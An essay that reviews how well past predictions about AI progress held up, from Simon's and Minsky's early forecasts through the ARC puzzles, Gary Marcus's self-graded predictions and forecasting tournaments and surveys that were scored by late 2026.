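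### Human-level machines by 1985

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell believed that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, and by 1956 they had a program that worked this way, the Logic Theorist. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. On their theory, reproducing the rest of human thinking seemed to be a matter of writing more rules. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

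In 1996, a program settled an algebra problem that had been open since the 1930s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Both took about 40 years instead of the predicted ten. The forecast that machines would be able to do all human work is now 41 years overdue.

Simon and Minsky made the mistake Mitchell describes. They treated logic and chess as the highest forms of intelligence and assumed that vision and common sense would be easier. In 1966 Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert assigned students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. By 1982 Minsky called AI one of the hardest problems science had ever attempted. He later blamed his colleagues for neglecting common-sense knowledge, so he changed his estimate of the difficulty more than his theory of intelligence.

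Believers in neural networks have made the same kind of mistake. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Reading images is only one part of a radiologist's job, as proving theorems is only one part of thinking, and radiologists are still in demand. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

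### Whether experts predicted better than other people

Simon's and Minsky's predictions are famous partly because they were wrong, so they may not be typical. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another, and the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had already failed.

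The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. The same person could therefore count as an expert on one occasion and a non-expert on another, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil did. Both authors accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown:

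| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All predictions | 36% | 22% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic group. The table can't show which group was most accurate, since many of the predicted dates had not yet passed. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) later examined five well-known cases in detail, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and Hubert Dreyfus's attack on AI. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and should give wider ranges.

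Public predictions also misrepresent what researchers believed. When the computer scientist Donald Michie polled his colleagues in 1972, most correctly thought human-level AI was more than 40 years away. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the poll as a single prediction, giving dozens of cautious scientists the same weight as one enthusiast.

### What learning from text was supposed to miss

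Critics of statistical learning made the opposite error. They predicted that a system trained on text would never be able to do certain things, and several of their examples were specific enough to test.

In 1957, Noam Chomsky wrote that any statistical model would have to treat "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as equally remote from English, because nobody had ever said either, though only the first is grammatical. In 2000, the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it assigned the grammatical sentence a probability about 200,000 times higher than the reversed one.

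Later tests covered far more of the language. BLiMP, which Alex Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. People agreed with the intended answer 89% of the time, and GPT-2, released in 2019, scored about 81%. In a 2023 competition that limited training to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears, the best model scored about 85%.

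How well language models judge grammar depends on how researchers test them. When Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked models directly whether sentences were grammatical, the answers were often wrong and changed when the question was repeated. Jennifer Hu and colleagues then measured the probabilities that models gave to the same constructions and found close agreement with people. Chomsky replies that predicting text well explains nothing about language. That may be true, but with this reply he gives up the claim that statistical models couldn't tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

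The standard test of common sense was the Winograd schema, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. The reader must decide what "it" refers to in a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where changing "big" to "small" reverses the answer. Levesque thought a system could hardly succeed without something we would call thinking. The best program at the first contest, in 2016, scored 58%, compared with about 45% for guessing. By 2019 a language model with extra training on similar sentences scored 90% on the usual set of 273 questions, close to people's scores.

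*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Vid Kocijan, Gary Marcus and three colleagues, accepts that AI had beaten the challenge but concludes that it was a poor test of common sense. This criticism has some merit, because some schemas contain words that give the answer away. On a larger set filtered to remove such clues, the best model of 2019 scored 79%, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 later scored 87.5%.

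In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. OpenAI's chatbots got this example right within about a year. LeCun still thinks that such systems lack a proper model of the physical world. One right answer doesn't refute that view, but it does count against it because he chose the example himself.

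In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni used an invented set of commands to test whether neural networks could systematically combine words they had learned. The networks learned to carry out "walk twice" and "run twice", but learned "jump" only on its own. A person who had learned these commands could "jump twice" without further lessons. The networks got over 99% of new commands right when Lake and Baroni held out commands at random, but only about 1% when the commands used "jump" in combinations the networks had never seen.

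In 2022 a Google team led by Denny Zhou gave a language model 14 examples and told it to break each command into parts. The model got 99% of the commands right, including ones longer than the examples. A year later Lake and Baroni overturned their own earlier result. They trained a standard network on thousands of tiny made-up languages, which gave it practice combining new words, and its error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1%. In a separate test with nonsense words, it did as well as people, who were right about 81% of the time. The network still failed on commands longer than those in its training.

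To test whether language models could reason about other minds, Michal Kosinski adapted the false-belief stories that psychologists tell children. In one type, a bag labeled as chocolate is full of popcorn, and the model must say what someone who has read only the label believes. Kosinski wrote 40 such tasks with eight variants each, and a model solved a task only if it got all eight right. Models from 2020 solved none of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75% in 2023, about as many as six-year-olds do.

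Tomer Ullman, who had helped write Lake's 2016 list of missing abilities, replied that GPT-3.5 failed when the task was changed slightly. It still answered that the person expected chocolate even when the bag was transparent. In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4o could state what a character knew in about 95% of cases, but correctly predicted what the character would do next in only about half. OpenAI's first reasoning model was much better at predicting what the character would do.

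People disagree about whether a machine that passes such a test has the ability or only imitates it, but a forecaster can more easily check whether the model still succeeds when the details change. By that standard, critics were often right about the models available at the time but wrong about those released a year or two later.

### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet designed his grid puzzles to avoid the dispute. He limited the knowledge they require to what infants know, according to the theory of core knowledge, so training on internet text should be little help.

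This worked for five years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a brute-force search through possible rules. GPT-3 solved none, and four years later GPT-4o solved about 5%. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* recounts a 2024 interview in which Chollet doubted that language models alone would solve the test and said that existing methods had plateaued, though he called it an empirical question. He also said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated that claim this October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

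Six months after the interview, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. GPT-4.5, a much larger model without the new reasoning training, got only about 10%, so Chollet had been right that bigger pretrained models would not solve the puzzles, though he had misjudged how soon another method would. He wrote in January 2025 that the original puzzles were the simplest possible test, and that passing meant a system had more than zero ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In Chollet (2025), *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the abstract of a conference talk, he repeated that pretraining had plateaued on true generalization.

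He and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the puzzles, had harder versions ready:

| Version | Released | The task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Infer a rule from a few grids | GPT-4o: 5% | o3, December 2024: 75.7–87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several rules interacting | o3: 3% | Contest winner, December 2026: 91.25% |
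| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 62.7% or 99.9% |

Early scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, suggested that little had changed, but later scores were much higher. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took the score as evidence against AGI within five years and suggested watching this test and its successor. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 contest and the best reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later. The contest rules limit hardware and forbid internet access, so the winners could not simply query the largest commercial models.

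ARC-AGI-3 was a more serious attempt to measure what Chollet means by intelligence. The player is not told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on about 500 members of the public, which set a human standard for how many actions each level takes. The scoring at launch squared the ratio of human actions to machine actions, so a model that needed 100 actions where the standard was 10 got 1%, not 10%. Under that rule, a model that finished every level would score 7.8% if it took about 3.6 times as many actions as the standard, and 62.7% if it took about 1.3 times as many. The low early scores therefore made models look further from people than they were, and made the jump that followed look bigger than it was.

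Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. In the foundation's standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that widely shared posts compare Astra's 99.9% in OpenAI's harness with Sol's 7.8% in the standard one. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both in the standard harness, which is still a gain of 54.9 percentage points in one generation. TNW adds that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none, far above its best score in the standard harness.

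The criticism is right about the publicity, but it is a weaker argument for human superiority. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and OpenAI's harness gives the model a similar kind of memory. ARC Prize believes that a real AGI should manage with the standard harness, and now reports scores for both harnesses.

In OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize staff had thought that even a machine that could finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. This was the most direct test yet of Chollet's idea that such models learn inefficiently, and within the games the prediction failed. One could object that Astra had already learned from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes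 prior experience into account, but the human comparison in ARC-AGI-3 does not.

During 2025, Chollet cut his expected wait for AGI from about ten years to about five. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that after Astra's result, he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his date earlier again. He and ARC Prize don't consider Astra to be AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself.

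The first version lasted five years, the second about 21 months and the third less than six. Each time, the designers picked puzzles that were easy for people but nearly impossible for the models of the time. This method reliably exposed real weaknesses but was a poor guide to how long they would last.

### Gary Marcus's record

Marcus has published more checkable predictions than any other skeptic, and he grades them himself. In *Review of past predictions*, posted at the start of 2025, he judged his seven main predictions for 2024 to be "pretty much right on the money", with o3 as a possible exception. He then made 25 predictions for 2025, at three levels of confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct.

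| Prediction | Made in | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's death will be linked to a chatbot | December 2022 | Correct in 2023 |
| OpenAI may come to look like WeWork, an office-rental company that collapsed | 2023 | Wrong so far; he admits misjudging investors |
| No huge advance in 2024 | March 2024 | Correct, unless o3 counts |
| No AGI in 2025 | January 2025 | Correct |
| Hallucinations, or confident false statements, will continue | January 2025 | Correct |
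| AI companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025 | January 2025 | Wrong |
| AI will not soon solve major mathematical problems | July 2025 | Wrong within about 15 months |
| AI will be an issue in the 2026 US midterm elections | Late 2025 | Correct |
| 2025 will be remembered as the peak of the bubble | Late 2025 | Looks wrong |
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Late 2025 | Open |

The score of 16 out of 17 is fair for the predictions it covers, but it excludes eight he was less sure of. Many of the 17 were safe, such as the prediction that copyright lawsuits would continue. In most of them, he predicted that something would not change much within a year, and forecasters with very different timelines could have agreed with him.

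Suppose that at the start of 2025 one forecaster expected AGI around 2030 and gave it a 3% chance of arriving in 2025, while another expected it around 2060 and gave it a 0.1% chance of arriving in 2025. The year ended without AGI, an outcome to which the first forecaster had given a 97% chance and the second 99.9%. This outcome favors the second forecast by a factor of only 1.03.

Marcus's prediction about mathematics is much more informative than "no AGI in 2025". In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast that AI would soon solve major problems, and Todd quotes Marcus's response as "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. If "fantasy" meant a 2% chance and someone who took Schmidt seriously would have said 30%, the outcome favors the second view by a factor of 15. Marcus would need about 90 successes like "no AGI in 2025" to offset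 that. These percentages are invented, and Marcus never gave one, but a tally that gives both predictions equal weight clearly overstates his accuracy.

His complaint about scaling is harder to judge. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that roughly half a trillion dollars had gone into a premise he had long thought unlikely to work, and that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. That was true then and may still be. But many readers took him to mean that progress would soon slow, and neither progress nor revenue growth did. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, ahead of superforecasters' expectations.

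In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called the system impressive and said its use of symbolic models of the games vindicated what he had campaigned for. Astra had written itself compact notes on objects, positions and rules, in a kind of algebra it made up as it went along. Marcus said the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

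At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage bet that it could and gave Marcus odds of ten to one. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. In September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten. That seems a strict reading, because another task is to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Astra had by then solved two open problems with proofs checked in this way. Even if that task counted, Brundage would need seven more to win.

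### The predictions that have held better

Unreliability has lasted longer than almost any other weakness skeptics listed. On a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for the model before it. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one. OpenAI's own benchmark gave a rate of 4.2%, but TNW quotes two Stanford researchers who found barely any detail about how the company measured it. Astra also did worse than its predecessor at supporting bank customers and reasoning over long documents. Marcus was right that the problem would persist, though it is shrinking.

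The skeptics were also right about agents in 2025. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes an agent that spent 14 minutes failing to pick an item from a drop-down menu. Programming was the exception, and agents are still strongest at it. Marcus's narrower claim, that models do best where a computer can check the answer, fits the record better than his broader claims.

Learning on the job looked like another lasting gap until very recently. Using a model doesn't change it, so even a very capable one can work for a week and learn nothing. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports on a test at Epoch AI in which models play a board game ten times. Three of the newest models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, are the first to improve substantially with practice, and they gain almost as much as people do. This shows that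 models can learn something from practice, though ten games are far less practice than the years a nurse or an engineer spends learning a job.

The prediction that physical skill would be hard to automate has held up best. Marcus expected humanoid robots to be impressive in demonstrations and nearly useless in homes, and none of the 2026 results that contradicted the skeptics required a body. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only after well over a decade of engineering for that one job. Simon and Minsky did not foresee that physical skills would take longer to automate than intellectual ones. The past 70 years support the forecast that wiring a house will take longer to automate than proving theorems.

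### Missing abilities or missing architectures

The skeptics' lists of missing abilities were mostly accurate. Networks in 2018 couldn't combine "jump" with "twice", and GPT-4o couldn't solve Chollet's puzzles. The forecasts went wrong when people assumed that each missing ability would need a new kind of machine.

More text and larger models were enough for grammar and most of the Winograd schemas. Lake and Baroni changed what a standard network practiced. OpenAI got most of the way through ARC-AGI-1 with a reasoning model. The network underneath was in most cases a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. (Someone who wrote in 2016 that AI needed a new architecture could fairly say that it arrived the next year.)

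The contest entries show that little about the underlying models had to change. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an ordinary open language model, shrunk to fit the permitted hardware. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test small programs that might transform the grids, and another agent checks and revises their answers. For ARC-AGI-3, an agent tries a few actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. Nobody trained the model on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its context or its notes. The system scored 87% and 76% on the public leaderboards, which Frieder credits to many modest improvements rather than any single one.

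Advocates of hybrid systems can cite this as support, since the model writes and tests programs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, gives a purer example, a program that contains no neural network yet solves 13% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the previous year's best neural system, it reached 32%, better than either alone.

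Symbols do seem to help. But in the systems that passed 85%, engineers gave a language model a place to run code and write notes, and the model made the symbols itself. They didn't have to work out how to combine a neural system with a symbolic one. The hybrid argument would support a late forecast only if all of these methods failed for a long time to produce some remaining ability, perhaps physical skill or the ability to learn on a job over years.

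### How the choice of examples affects the verdict

A writer can make the skeptics look foolish by listing tests that machines have passed, or the enthusiasts by quoting Simon. Some of this selection is unavoidable, because an ability enters the record only when someone builds a test for it, and a good test also gives developers something to aim at. Vague claims, such as that machines will never truly understand, can't be shown wrong, so they are never counted as failed predictions.

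Counting only tested abilities can overstate how often skeptics were wrong. For example, skeptics in 2018 might have named 20 abilities that they thought machines would not learn from data. If researchers built clear tests for ten of them and machines have since passed eight, a review of the tests would show the skeptics to be wrong 80% of the time. But if machines have acquired only two of the ten untested abilities, the true figure is 50%. Machines would have acquired fewer of the untested abilities because abilities that are hard to test are also hard to train.

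Test designers also introduce bias by choosing items that current models fail. Scores on such a test can only rise, so a rapid rise is less surprising than it looks. Scores on the next test then start near zero, which makes it look as if models have learned nothing.

The best protection is to choose the list of tasks before anyone knows the answers and to include tasks that are hard to score. The bet between Marcus and Brundage does this better than any benchmark, because five of its ten tasks involve films, novels, biographies, screenplays and books, and a panel of judges will have to decide what counts.

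## Which groups' short-range forecasts were most accurate

Tournaments and surveys set their questions before anyone knows the answers, so they test forecasters more fairly than a list of famous predictions does. By late 2026, enough of these questions had outcomes to compare several groups. AI researchers, superforecasters and the public mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress, while company leaders mostly overestimated it. None of the scores separates economists from other experts, and cognitive scientists have made no scorable group forecasts.

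### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned in 2022 to what then happened on four tests of AI:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exams from high school to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
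| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, though they were still surprised.

Part of the experts' advantage may come from a habit of expecting their own technology to advance quickly. The same habit made experts less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 320,000. The machines captured about 10,000.

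The experts led on the AI questions but not across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

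An earlier comparison also ranked the superforecasters behind AI experts. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt began paying forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on MATH and MMLU. They expected 12.7% on MATH by mid-2022, but the best model scored 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked Metaculus and his own forecasts first, followed by the XPT's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The XPT had no questions about 2023, so he judged its groups by comparing their 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' median forecast gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, but a model reached 69.6% by June 2023.

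Sarma and colleagues cite this work as evidence that machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year while superforecasters did not. But Steinhardt based his first-year impression of the researchers on hallway conversations. In the second year, the researchers wrote down probabilities and could win a little money, so they may just have tried harder.

### AI researchers' milestones

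AI Impacts has asked AI researchers to date the same 32 milestones in more than one round of ESPAI. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, scored the first two rounds about a year after ChatGPT came out. Some of his results were:

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
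| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

The 2016 respondents predicted six milestones too early and six too late. By the time Alexander scored the 2022 respondents, AI had achieved nine milestones, all earlier than they had predicted and eight outside their 90% range. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as beating poker champions. ChatGPT achieved five more within three months of the survey, though respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

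Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current year is. In the second round, six years after the first, the forecast date for a typical milestone was three years later. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky that AI reached many milestones in about the number of years that sounded reasonable.

The 2022 result looks worse than it was because the earliest checkable date was 2024, and before then only underestimates of progress could show up. Still, if each of the 32 milestones had less than a 10% chance of arriving so early, about three at most would be expected to do so, but eight did.

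### LEAP's forecasts and a bias in early scoring

LEAP's forecasts are more recent, and AI has already overtaken several of them:

| Question | Asked | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | 2025 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Late 2025 | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% within weeks |
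| Time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May 2026, since exceeded |
| Share of US work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

Revenue grew faster than expected too. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July.

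Some of these misses are smaller than they look. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026. A wrong answer key can limit even a perfect model's score, so part of the rise to 94% may come from the corrections. But the panelists were trying to predict how well AI would do at this kind of mathematics, and it did far better than they expected.

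The programming score is based on only 15 problems, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The best score rose from 7% to 33%, but the number of problems solved by at least one model rose only from three to five. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the best score at the end of 2025.

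Panelists underestimated AI-assisted work largely because they saw an outdated starting figure of 2%. A forecast of 4% meant that AI's use would double, but it grew by only about 40% from the 4.1% starting figure that Murphy and colleagues later adopted.

Scoring forecasts before their target dates also biases the results toward finding forecasts that were too low. A forecast of 75% by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but it can't prove too high until 2030. Even if half of LEAP's 2030 forecasts are too low and half are too high, only the low ones can be shown to be wrong before 2030. In the table, only the question about work had reached its date. This bias can't explain a miss as large as the one on FrontierMath, though, since only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more even by 2030.

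### Mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, ESPAI's respondents expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, by September 2026.

Researchers' forecasts for mathematics had never been stable. According to Alexander, their date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top journal moved from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 one. In 2023 they expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-level problem in 27 years and to reach HLMI in 24, although HLMI means doing every task, which should include mathematicians' work. Those dates can't have come from a careful estimate of what each milestone requires.

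LEAP's panelists did better. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports their forecasts from August and September 2025 on whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public all gave similar answers, so expertise in a particular field helped little. The top quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while the bottom quarter gave 10% or less.

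Panelists with low forecasts noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Several thought that AI would need an entirely new design to produce deep new concepts. Others pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which partly explains some of the low figures for 2027 and 2030.

The optimists relied on AI's rapid progress, the ease of checking proofs and a remark by Demis Hassabis. In January 2025 he had said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within a year and a half. OpenAI announced a solution 20 months after his remark. In this case a company leader's statement was a much better guide than the surveys, though some panelists had dismissed it as corporate talk.

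Todd himself had given it only a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He thought finding new ideas might be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems, so this was not a single lucky result. Mathematicians were also using AI in ordinary work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August 2026, with 6% crediting it with a substantial research contribution.

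### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, avoids the bias toward early surprises because all its questions had the same deadline. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports predictions about the state of AI at the end of 2025, which 421 people made between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most were early in their careers, and most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI found that half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would turn out extremely badly. The respondents were much more bullish than the researchers in ESPAI.

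Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score shown to respondents | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
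| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, one was somewhat too high and two were too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it first used a result of 66.3% and later raised that figure to 72.6%.

During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of 24%, which was already higher than the median year-end forecast of everyone who had answered before the announcement. The accurate 40% forecast therefore depended a good deal on people who had already seen the biggest advance of the period. For Cybench, by contrast, respondents saw a starting score of 35%. The organizers did not yet know about testing by the UK or US government, and a US evaluation had already measured 45%.

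The group's forecasts were less accurate outside benchmarks. The group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. The group gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", and Epoch AI judges that OpenAI did so. The group also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

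Forecasters who expected rapid progress could also overestimate it. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median of 15 forecasters was 65.7%, about 25 points above the result. A very high score was too optimistic a forecast for 2025 but would have been too cautious for late 2026.

### Company leaders and other bold forecasters

Company leaders have made many predictions that failed. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted only one as correct, that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. (The fourth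 was Hinton's forecast about radiologists.)

Five predictions are a very small sample, and the site chooses the most prominent ones, which are more likely to be extreme. Most leaders' dates for AGI can't be scored yet. Murphy and colleagues put those dates between 2026 and 2029, and Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 has not quite reached its deadline.

Overall, measurable progress also fell behind the pace predicted in the scenario *AI 2027*, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

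A simple trend line did well at predicting when AI would match skilled human forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used one to project a match in late 2026 on ForecastBench, the Institute's test of forecasting skill. The Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched them (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

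Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI has drawn level and notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters have beaten AI in every quarterly contest. The same company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* puts superforecasters first on the test's overall leaderboard and quotes one who expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the contest results support its view.

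### Where caution was right

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and so far they have been right. Murphy and colleagues cite several studies that find small overall effects on jobs, though one found that hiring of young workers had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. At the 15 largest technology companies, the share of new hires with a year's experience or less fell from 15% in 2023 to about 7% in late 2025. Forecasters disagree about whether AI or the wider economy caused the decline.

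According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), a panel from Stanford's hundred-year study of AI concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way". This can be true even though revenue beat the forecasts, because companies have also spent enormous sums on chips and data centers.

The lack of economic disruption counts against the leaders who predicted it, but it does little to show which of the other groups were more accurate. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while, as would a skeptic who expected AGI in 2080.

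### Todd's ranking

Todd compared the groups' forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that company leaders had been a little too optimistic, while AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, and superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. He suggests that when a company leader predicted something within six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months.

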